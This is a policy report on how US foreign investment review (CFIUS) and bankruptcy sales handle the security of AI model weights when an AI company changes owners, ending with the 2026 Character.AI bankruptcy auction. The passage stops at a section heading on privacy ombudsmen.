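# Foreign investment screening and the security of whoever buys an AI company

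## What is at stake when an AI company changes hands

Investment screening is government review of a purchase or investment on national security grounds. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, does this review, but it can examine a deal only if a foreign person is buying or investing. Many other countries run similar reviews. Officials long worried that a rival state would own assets such as ports, arms makers or telephone networks. They now also review deals for AI companies, whose main asset is a set of files. If the buyer guards those files badly, a rival state that officials would have barred from buying the company could steal them.

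### Model weights

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, software processes enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they also have its architecture, a much smaller description of how the weights fit together. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, take up terabytes. That much data is hard to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a few portable drives.

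A model's weights cost far more to produce than to use. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that cost, but would still need the model's architecture, which a skilled person might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for about 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are now old and the sums have grown. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, put the research and development behind model weights in the billions of dollars and describe the weights as priority targets for state intelligence services.

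A stolen copy of a model file is identical to the original, so it is worth almost as much to anyone who wants what the model can do. The thief does not get the company's customers or the staff who would build the next version.

Theft of weights is also permanent, because a company cannot switch off a model on somebody else's computers and anyone with one copy can make more. The theft may go unnoticed, since the company still has the original. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that a thief can remove the model's safety training and that the developer loses all say over who uses the model and for what. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

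### How weights change hands lawfully

Model weights can pass to a new owner in several ways, and who holds the files the day after the deal can vary depending on the transfer.

In a share sale, the buyer acquires all or part of the company from its shareholders. The company still owns the model weights, and at first the same engineers guard them on the same servers. But the new owner sets the security budget, appoints the head of security and decides whether to connect the company's systems to its own. Any damage to security is likely to happen over months. The buyer of a small stake may get no access to the weights, though a board seat or a right to technical information would bring it closer to having access. RAND lists investor vetting among the measures a developer needs against state attackers.

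An asset sale transfers the weights, code, data and perhaps the brand. The buyer then keeps the files on systems of its own choosing, and the people who used to guard them may have stayed with the seller. The seller may still have the files too, because delivering a file means copying it, and the original stays in backups and on test servers until somebody deletes it. According to Thiergart, some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops in May 2025. A contract can require the seller to delete everything, but the buyer has no sure way to check. RAND warns that a thief needs only one forgotten, less secure copy, even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

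A lender can take an AI company's assets through foreclosure even if the company doesn't want to sell. Companies often pledge assets as collateral when they borrow, and the collateral can include intellectual property. If the borrower defaults, US commercial law lets the lender take the collateral and sell it, or in some cases keep it as repayment, usually without a court's approval. A bank or credit fund, or whoever buys from it, then controls the company's files. Few lenders employ people who could run or protect a frontier model, so in practice a lender may leave the files where they are, with whatever staff remain, until it finds a buyer. If the borrower pledged its shares instead, the lender is in the same position as a share buyer, and the company keeps the files.

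A bankrupt US company usually sells its assets under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. A first bidder, called the stalking horse, makes an offer that sets the minimum price. Others may then bid higher at auction, and a judge approves the winner, who generally takes the assets free of old claims. Character.AI, a chatbot company, went through a bankruptcy sale in 2026. Until the deal closes, the company's files stay with the company or a trustee, sometimes for months, while money runs short and employees look for other jobs. After closing, the winning bidder holds the files. As after any asset sale, stray copies may remain on systems that nobody has much reason to maintain.

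The files need not move in any of these deals. Many developers rent their computing power, so the new holder may receive control of a cloud account and the keys that decrypt its contents.

### Security competence and the five security levels

Security competence is an owner's ability to keep an asset from being stolen or leaked. The evidence for it is the owner's staff, controls, budget and record. Nationality and intentions are separate matters, because loyal and hostile owners alike can be careless or very good at keeping secrets.

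RAND supplied a yardstick in 2024 with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each corresponds to the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
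- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach this level.

The levels are cumulative, and the demands on an owner rise steeply. SL2 requires qualified security staff to be available at all times. SL3 adds experience with state hacking groups, a programme against insider threats, and well-funded outside teams that try to break in. SL4 requires a security team that can discover software flaws no one else knows about and has the authority to resist pressure from other managers. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

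An owner's record is awkward evidence. Known lapses do count. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists several at Anthropic, among them a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model on limited release. A clean record proves much less, because most intruders of the state-backed kind, by RAND's account, stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Nor is there an agreed way for an outsider to check. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing the security of AI companies seventh among the most important tasks still ahead. (Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, as they disclose.)

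Estimates of the leading developers' security levels rose after May 2025, but the most recent is lower. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's objection that the assessors had no access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of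 unknown flaws, from the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them.

So a buyer of one of these companies would have to reach roughly SL3 to keep the weights as secure as they are now. If it managed only SL2, crime syndicates and insiders would have a fair chance of stealing them. The difference would be smaller for a top intelligence service, which SL3 does not reliably keep out. Critics of weak owners sometimes overlook that a careless buyer adds to the number of possible thieves more than it helps the most capable ones.

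Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access. These measures cost money, and they could also slow the development of new models, as Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. An owner who has just paid a high price and wants the next product soon has an obvious reason to postpone these measures.

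### Three buyers whom the review may miss

The case against judging buyers mainly by nationality rests on the premise that a rival state barred from buying an AI company can still steal from whoever does. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes China's motive for theft. Stolen models could strengthen its military and its hacking operations. Chinese developers could also use them to train smaller, cheaper models, and so get around US limits on the export of advanced chips. A purchase is expensive, hard to hide, and needs the consent of the government that screens it. Theft needs no consent and may cost little if the owner is careless. In that case, banning the purchase changes little except how the rival state gets the technology.

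CFIUS has no power over a purchase by an American company under American control. A retailer or advertising group with weak security (SL1) could buy an AI developer and move the model weights onto its ordinary company network. Competition authorities might look at the buyer's market share, but no one would have to review its security before the sale.

Distressed sales raise a different problem, because the buyer can be anyone and the seller's security weakens before the sale. Creditors want a quick sale at the best price. Meanwhile, even SL2 requires qualified security staff around the clock, and a company struggling to meet its payroll will have difficulty keeping them.

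CFIUS can review purchases by buyers from allied countries. Critics complain that officials who look mainly for ties to a rival state may find none and clear the deal without learning much about how the buyer protects its systems.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue more broadly, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. If they are right, that responsibility would seem to extend to changes of ownership.

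The premise has a weakness, though, that favours the present system. Someone who buys an AI company gets its know-how as well as the weights a thief could steal. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), this know-how cannot be isolated as a single digital artefact and is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A rival state that owned a developer would have all of it, along with every later model. The buyer's nationality also affects security directly. In a 2024 study, RAND cautioned that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. The buyer's country therefore matters, and critics have to show that considering it alone is a poor substitute for also examining the buyer's security.

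### Open models and ageing models

The theft of a model's weights is a serious loss only if the thief could not have got an equally good model for free. Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download and lose control of them once they do, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. According to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*, Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop computers. RAND left such models out of its study because securing one copy of a public file has no value. When a company that publishes weights is acquired, the buyer's security matters for the company's unpublished models and its users' data, but hardly at all for the published weights.

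Closed models lose value as better ones appear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can carry a simulated attack on a computer network. On one such test, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, matched Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. The lag varies, though. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model weaker than Opus 4.5 and seven months older than V4-Pro. An ageing model can still do whatever harm it could do when it was new, but each month a thief gains less by stealing it instead of downloading a free one. A company that has run out of money is also less likely than a thriving one to own the newest model, so age may matter most in bankruptcy sales, where the files are least well guarded.

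## How the United States reviews a foreign buyer

President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. It reportedly met only ten times between 1975 and 1980 (Floyd, *Take the Money and Run*, 2025), and it had no power to stop the purchases it studied. In 1988 Congress gave the President the power to block foreign takeovers, which CFIUS reviews first. Nine departments and White House offices now sit on the committee, which the Treasury chairs, and they decide by consensus.

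### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review only what the law calls a covered transaction. This is usually a merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The U.S. Code defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not the owner uses that power.

The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) extended reviews to some investments that don't give the investor control of the company. The US business must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. An AI developer may qualify because of the data it holds on its users, or because export controls cover its technology. The investor must also gain a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in certain decisions, such as how the company uses or releases critical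 technology.

CFIUS can also review a change in an existing investor's rights that would have the same effect, and any arrangement designed to evade review. FIRRMA directs CFIUS to treat bankruptcy sales and defaults like other deals.

### Filing, deadlines and outcomes

Most filings are voluntary, with two main exceptions. *Mandatory declarations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the parties to file if a foreign government holds a substantial interest in the buyer and the buyer is acquiring a substantial interest in one of the sensitive businesses just described, though some allied governments are exempt. Under a rule the Treasury published in the Federal Register in 2020, they must also file if the business makes critical technology that it would need US authorisation to export to the buyer.

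Other buyers can choose not to file. However, CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out, so a buyer who doesn't file could have to sell the company years after paying for it. Parties who file and win clearance receive a safe harbour, which means CFIUS and the President will not reopen the deal unless the parties misled officials or seriously breached an agreed condition.

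Floyd argues that these incentives work badly when an American company sells everything it has, because the seller takes the money and leaves while the foreign buyer bears the risk of penalties. The same would apply to an AI company that sold all its weights and code. CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine.

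The parties can begin with a declaration, a short form, and CFIUS must respond within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or reply that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. If CFIUS refers the case to the President, the President has 15 days to decide. These stages should take no more than 105 days in total, but parties often withdraw and refile to gain time. They withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and submitted new ones in 51 of those cases.

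Most reviews end in clearance. CFIUS covered 347 transactions in 2025, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. In its own report for that year, CFIUS states that it cleared 67 per cent of them within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when it had no funding. It adopted conditions for 25 notices, about 12 per cent of all notices. In 15 of these cases it cleared the purchase after signing a mitigation agreement, and most of the other ten concerned deals that the parties had abandoned. Two notices ended in a presidential order prohibiting the purchase and requiring the buyer to sell. In seven more cases, the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed.

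The law requires CFIUS to keep the parties' information confidential, including the fact that they filed. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often a buyer's weak security changed the outcome of a review, and have to rely mainly on the wording of the rules.

### The risk test

Before CFIUS can impose conditions or refer a deal to the President, it must analyse the risk and support the analysis with credible evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis* (2020) divides the risk into three elements:

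- **Threat:** whether a foreign person has the "intent and capability" to act against US national security.
- **Vulnerability:** how far the nature of the US business leaves it open to such harm.
- **Consequence:** the effects on national security that could reasonably follow if the threat actor exploited those vulnerabilities.

CFIUS must also find that other laws do not give the government adequate authority to deal with the problem, according to its description of the framework.

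Carelessness fits poorly into this test. A buyer that leaves model weights on a badly defended network does not intend to harm the United States, and bad security is not a capability to take action. A company that cannot protect its own systems is probably also bad at breaking into other people's, so incompetence could even lower its threat rating. Weak security fits better under vulnerability, but that definition refers to the US business, not the buyer. A well-protected AI developer could therefore appear to have low vulnerability even if the buyer planned to dismiss half of the developer's security team.

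The regulation can also be read more broadly, because it refers to "a foreign person", which need not mean the buyer. On this reading, the threat is a foreign intelligence service with the intent and capability to steal the weights, and the buyer's neglect makes the US business more vulnerable to it. This reading has some support in CFIUS's annual report, which lists among the committee's concerns deals that could help technology reach third parties not directly related to the buyer. Officials would still need credible evidence that the sale itself adds to the danger, since the same service may already be trying to steal the weights from the current owner. They would also need a foreign buyer before they could open a case.

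### The same buyer under three kinds of ownership

Suppose an American developer protects its frontier model's weights at SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders. A buyer offers to buy the whole company and plans to move the weights onto its own network, which reaches only SL1, enough to stop amateurs. The table shows how CFIUS would probably treat the offer from three different owners.

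| | US fund | British company | Company with Chinese state ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can CFIUS review the deal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the parties file? | No | Only if an exception applies | Yes, if the state's interest is substantial |
| Threat | Not assessed | Low | High |
| Vulnerability and consequence | Not assessed | Serious | Serious |
| Likely outcome | The sale goes ahead | Clearance, perhaps with conditions | Prohibition, or the buyer withdraws |

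The US fund is outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, even if some of its money comes from abroad. Under FIRRMA, foreign investors can sit on a fund's advisory committee without bringing its minority investments under review, provided that an American manager runs the fund and the foreign investors neither control its decisions nor see non-public technical information. Similarly, in the worked examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign person*, an ordinary company with foreign shareholders is not a foreign person if US nationals own the rest of its equity and no foreign investor controls it.

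CFIUS could review the British company's purchase because it would put a US business under foreign control. Officials would check the buyer's shareholders and business partners for links to a rival state. If they found none, they would probably rate the threat as low, however valuable the weights. They could ask how the company protects its systems and make better protection a condition of the sale, but a low threat rating would make that condition harder to justify. The company might even get a faster review. *M&A in the AI Era* (Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast track for investors from allied countries that the Treasury began testing in 2025.

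Officials would rate the threat from the company with Chinese state ties as high, even if its managers wished the United States no harm, because the state could direct them. If the deal would give the state control of the developer, the case would normally go to a full investigation. The buyer's poor network security would hardly affect the result, and improving it would not help the buyer much, because intent would still be the main concern.

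The weights would be equally easy for an outside hacker to steal from any of these buyers. CFIUS would have strong grounds to block only the Chinese buyer, and that buyer's weak network security would not be one of them.

### Where cybersecurity enters the review

Congress foresaw part of this problem. Under FIRRMA, CFIUS may consider whether a deal is likely to create "new cybersecurity vulnerabilities" in the United States or make existing ones worse. That wording covers accidents as well as attacks, because it concerns a deal's effect, not anyone's intent. CFIUS may also consider a foreign buyer's history of complying with US law, which could include past penalties for losing customers' data. But Congress put both points in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind the committee.

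President Joe Biden went further in September 2022 with the White House's *Executive Order 14083* (2022), which requires CFIUS to consider, where relevant, the "cybersecurity posture, practices, capabilities, and access" of both the buyer and the US business. The order is still in force, and CFIUS cites it in its current framework.

Under the same sentence, however, a buyer's cybersecurity matters only if it could allow a foreign person who might act against US national security, or that person's associates, to carry out an intrusion or other malicious activity. Inside Cybersecurity reported that an official explaining the order to reporters paired the "cybersecurity capabilities of the foreign investor" with the "cybersecurity practices of the domestic entity". The official seems to have had in mind a foreign investor who might attack and an American company that has to defend itself. A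 friendly buyer that cannot defend itself fits that description only if officials treat its weakness as an opening for someone hostile. The order does not help with American buyers either, because it left CFIUS's jurisdiction unchanged, as the White House fact sheet *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Robust Reviews* (2022) confirmed.

More recent guidance is easier to apply to accidental transfers. Gibson Dunn's *Risky Business* (2026) reports that on 29 July 2026 the Treasury released a risk matrix, a table by CFIUS staff of eight common kinds of risk. For technology transfer, the staff describe a threat from a foreign person who intends to allow an unauthorised transfer "or take actions that could result in such transfer". Moving a model's weights to an insecure network could be such an action. The staff also say that mitigation is meant to prevent such transfers "whether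 intentional or unintentional".

The matrix probably changes less than this wording suggests. It still defines threat by intent and capability, and it lists a lack of robust safeguards as a weakness of the US business. Staff warn that the matrix is illustrative and not a final position, and Gibson Dunn found nothing in it that would be new to specialists. The matrix is good evidence that officials can consider a foreign buyer's carelessness, but they have no clear duty to do so.

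### What a mitigation agreement can require

CFIUS has its best chance to improve a buyer's security when it sets conditions. A mitigation agreement can require the company to:

- adopt plans for cyber, data and technology security that CFIUS has approved;
- separate its computer networks from the owner's;
- limit who can enter its buildings or log in to its systems;
- appoint a security officer whom the US government accepts;
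- pay for an outside monitor and independent audits;
- get the government's consent before it stores data somewhere else.

These terms could solve most of the problem with the British buyer. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, managed by its existing staff, so the buyer's own network would hardly matter. CFIUS usually writes such limits to guard against foreign influence, but they also protect a company from its owner's mistakes. They would help less if the owner underfunded the security team, unless the agreement also set standards for staff and budget.

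Buyers can offer some safeguards themselves. For AI deals that raise national security concerns, Barlow and colleagues suggest buying a minority stake without control, limiting access to data by contract, or leaving sensitive technology out of the sale. In *A Guide to Cybersecurity to Address CFIUS Considerations*, the consultancy K2 Integrity urges the parties to prepare robust cybersecurity plans, partly to avoid having to accept a monitor. This suggests that the quality of a buyer's plans affects some reviews, though a consultancy has a commercial interest in giving that advice.

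The government then has to check that companies keep their promises. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Officials made 40 site visits that year, where they interviewed staff, inspected records and tested access controls. At that rate, they would visit each company about once every six years if they spread the visits evenly. Monitors and auditors do some of the checking in between. In 2024 officials made 79 visits and CFIUS imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, another law firm's summary.

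CFIUS also seems less eager to sign new agreements. Pillsbury attributes lower mitigation figures in 2025 partly to lapses in government funding, but adds that fewer agreements suit the Trump administration's aim of speeding up investment. Gibson Dunn sees an effort to avoid complex and open-ended terms. Avoiding them may be sensible in many industries, but securing an AI developer is an open-ended task, because attackers keep improving and each new model needs protection.

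### The case for judging buyers by nationality

Governments can compel companies under their authority to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese owner could be honest, well run and excellent at security and still have to hand over the model weights. The White House made a similar point in Executive Order 14083, warning that a deal with an ordinary commercial purpose may pose an unacceptable risk because of the foreign person's "legal environment". Locks and passwords that keep outsiders from the weights don't remove this risk, because the owner can order an employee to copy them.

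Ownership also gives a rival state lasting access to a company's know-how and later models, which a theft of weights would not. The owner can legally appoint the directors, send in its own engineers and choose what the company trains next. It can also do harm without copying files, for instance by cutting off supplies to the US government or making a product worse. CFIUS lists both dangers in its risk matrix. Even if a rival state could steal every American company's models, the United States would still have good reason to stop it from buying one of those companies.

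Officials can also establish a buyer's ties more easily than its competence at security. Share registers, loan contracts and intelligence reports can show who controls a company. Some buyers hide behind funds and shell companies, but intelligence agencies can help trace them. Security is much harder to judge in 45 days because outsiders have no agreed way to audit it. Even if a buyer's security were good at the time of the review, the buyer could cut the security budget a year later, and the safe harbour would keep CFIUS from reopening the case unless the cut breached an agreement.

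Finally, a country that wants foreign investment needs to limit which purchases it screens. In FIRRMA, Congress declared that the United States should "enthusiastically welcome and support foreign investment", as long as national security allows, partly so that other countries would do the same. It noted that companies from the seven largest investing countries, all allies, produced 72.1 per cent of the value added by foreign-owned companies in the United States in 2015. A test of every foreign buyer's security would therefore apply mainly to buyers from allied countries.

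Such a test would also strain the committee. Congress recorded that CFIUS reviews rose by 55 per cent between 2011 and 2016, while the staff assigned to them grew by only 11 per cent. A test for foreigners alone would look like protectionism. A British bidder would have to meet a standard that an American rival could ignore, and officials who disliked a deal for economic reasons could cite the buyer's poor security instead. Floyd describes US companies as already "playing a guessing game" about whether the committee would regard their business as sensitive, and a vague standard of competence would add to their uncertainty.

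### The critics' reply

Critics can accept most of this argument. A state's power over its companies is a good reason to keep a rival state from buying an AI developer, and it defeats any proposal to replace the nationality test with one for security competence. But it is no reason to let a buyer who is careless about security have one. The stronger proposal keeps the present test and adds a second one for security.

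Nationality is also an imperfect guide to who will steal technology. In its report for 2025, CFIUS says US intelligence agencies judge that foreign governments are extremely likely to use a range of methods to obtain critical American technology. It adds that countries with closer ties to the United States have also used cyber espionage to get it.

A buyer's security competence is hard to measure precisely, but a rough check may be enough. Officials already approve security plans and inspect access controls at companies with mitigation agreements. They could notice that a buyer has no security staff on duty at night, or wants to keep frontier weights on its office network, without having to distinguish SL3 from SL4. A basic check would miss buyers whose security is weaker than their documents suggest, but it would catch some of the worst. It could also become a continuing duty, so that a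 buyer could not pass the review and then cut its security budget.

The argument for open investment is strongest against a broad test that applies only to foreign buyers. A narrower rule could cover only sales that include the unpublished weights of a frontier model, which few companies own. If it applied to American and foreign buyers alike, it would not favour domestic bidders. CFIUS could not adopt that rule by itself. An executive order can add to the factors that the committee considers, but only Congress can extend its jurisdiction to purchases by Americans.

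## The bankruptcy sale of Character.AI in 2026

Character.AI is a service where people chat with AI characters, often designed by other users. Former Google researchers founded the company that runs it, Character Technologies, in 2021. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and seven weeks later it auctioned its app, its users' chats and its AI models. The winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had been formed less than three weeks earlier. It is an American company with an American backer, and CFIUS can review only purchases by foreign persons, so any check on this buyer had to come mainly from the bankruptcy court. In early December the sale still needed the judge's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

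### Why the company had to sell

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and possible legal liabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A mother sued the company in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that a chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The case settled in October 2026. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and other states were investigating whether the company had exposed minors to sexual content, let characters pose as doctors and broken privacy laws. They tried to negotiate terms with the company but had no agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

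These disputes deterred buyers. Rijo reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) that before the bankruptcy, the company's banker approached about 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it considered unusable. A seller with so few offers can hardly reject a bidder because the bidder's security looks weak.

### How a Section 363 sale works

A company that files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code usually keeps running its business while it works out how to pay its creditors. Everything it owns becomes part of a bankruptcy estate, and Section 363 lets it sell that property if a judge approves. A typical sale has five steps:

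1. The company asks the judge to approve rules for the auction, including deadlines and minimum bids.
2. It signs a contract with a first bidder, the stalking horse.
3. Rivals inspect the business and submit their own offers. If any of them qualify, the company holds an auction.
4. The company picks a winner, and often a backup, and the judge holds a hearing on the sale.
5. The winner pays and takes the assets.

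A stalking horse pays for lawyers and research and may then lose to a higher bid, so it usually gets a break-up fee if it loses. Disney, the stalking horse for part of Character.AI's assets, bid $20 million and would have received $700,000 if a rival had won them. The rival would have had to offer at least $21.7 million, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026).

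Many of these sales take only two or three months, and Character.AI planned to finish in 80 days. A fast sale protects the price, since users and staff gradually leave a bankrupt company, but it also gives outsiders little time to study a buyer.

At the hearing, the company must show a sound business reason for selling and a price that is the highest or otherwise best on offer. It must also have given proper notice to creditors and other affected people. The buyer must have acted in good faith, meaning without fraud or collusion. A buyer taking over contracts must also give "adequate assurance of future performance", which in practice means showing that it can pay its suppliers and do what the contracts require.

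A buyer could pass all these tests without employing any security engineers. The words "otherwise best" allow a company to choose a lower bid that is better in other ways, and a bidder's weak security could be a reason to prefer a rival. But someone has to raise the issue, and the creditors, who have the most money at stake, mainly want the highest price.

### Model weights as property of the estate

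Bankruptcy law has no special rules for model weights. They belong to the estate along with the company's code, brand and other assets, and the company can sell whatever rights it has in them.

Rights to a model's weights are less clear than rights to a building. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them rather than a person. The owner's best protection is probably trade secret law, which covers valuable information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the company built its model on another developer's, that developer's licence still applies, and the buyer gets no more rights than the company had.

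A leak before closing could destroy part of what the estate is selling, so creditors have a reason to want good security until the sale closes. They lose no money if a leak happens after they have been paid.

### From Disney's bid to the auction

On 13 October, the day after the filing, Character.AI asked the court to accept Disney as its stalking horse bidder. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, along with certain legal claims. It did not bid for the app or its users. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) links to a report that Disney had also budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff. If many of the engineers move to Disney, whoever buys the platform will need other people to maintain it.

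On 4 November the judge approved the auction rules, which let Character.AI name a second stalking horse for everything outside Disney's licence. The company chose Smirks and Pangs on 14 November. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bidder had existed for one day, according to Delaware's company register. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over certain liabilities. Its break-up fee was $350,000, or 3.5 per cent of the cash price.

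The bidder was one day old, so it had no record of keeping anything safe. Anyone judging its security competence would have had to look at its owners and planned staff, and the public did not know who they were. The bidder's age is not itself suspicious, because investors often set up a new company for a single purchase to keep its debts separate from their other business.

On 19 November, the company asked the court for permission to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret. It argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, objected to the choice of Smirks and Pangs. So did the consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court.

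Character.AI then named the backer as Octave Advisors, an investment firm in New York. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that both objectors withdrew. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, as Constantin reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

The court-approved rules in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set 18 November as the deadline for challenging the choice of Smirks and Pangs, four days after the company announced it. After the auction, parties could still object to how the company had run it and to changes in a stalking horse's contract. They could object to the winning bidder, or to its ability to perform, only if that bidder had not been a stalking horse.

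Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. It raised its cash offer to $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the whole bid at more than $32 million, including "other valuable consideration". Disney kept its licence at the original price. Immersive Holdings LLC became the backup bidder and can buy the platform if the first deal fails. Character.AI expects to close both sales around 31 December, if the judge approves them.

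The process worked well for the creditors. The cash price more than doubled in under three weeks. The auction also produced a second willing buyer, so the judge could reject Smirks and Pangs without necessarily leaving the company unsold.

### What the buyer gets

The list of assets in the November filing, as Rijo describes it, includes:

- the website and mobile apps;
- all AI models and weights;
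- users' account information and chats;
- advertising and analytics data, and the accounts through which the company earns money from advertisements;
- the brand and nine patents;
- 55 contracts.

Many of the chats are intimate. Users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The users' records also include IP addresses, details that may reveal their location, and risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged.

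After the auction, the company announced that it would exclude the accounts of users under 18 and the associated data from the sale. This seems to have been a late change, since state officials were still objecting to the sale of children's chats at the end of November. The states count more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million whose users gave an age under 18. About 19 million would therefore still go to the buyer. Some of those probably belong to minors too, because the company relied for years on the ages that users typed in.

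Excluding the children's data from the sale does not by itself make it safe. The company did not mention deletion in its announcement. If it keeps the records after selling its business, it will be bankrupt and have little reason to pay for security.

Disney may also receive a copy of the weights, because a company that licenses a model needs the files to run it independently. Good security at Smirks and Pangs would not protect that copy.

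### The terms of the contract

On 5 November Character.AI published a standard contract for bidders, with blanks for the price and the assets. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract transferred everything "as is" and gave the buyer almost no recourse after closing. Such terms are common in bankruptcy, where the seller may soon have no money to pay damages. But if hackers are already inside the systems, or a former employee has kept a copy of the weights, the buyer has to deal with the problem alone.

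Smirks and Pangs signed its version of the contract on 16 November, before the auction raised the price. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI made statements to the buyer about users' consent to the use of their data, its age checks, and its dealings with state officials. These promises lapse when the sale closes. Users would gain little from them even if they lasted, because they were made to the buyer. The buyer made no commitment in the contract to any privacy or safety rules after closing.

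The contract also depends on the judge issuing an order that lets the chats move without further consent, protects the buyer from claims over earlier conversations, and imposes no obligations the buyer has not accepted. If the judge added a security condition, Smirks and Pangs could presumably refuse it and withdraw. It might well accept a reasonable condition after bidding so much, but a judge who has to consider the creditors will be careful about asking for one.

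### When a court appoints a privacy ombudsman

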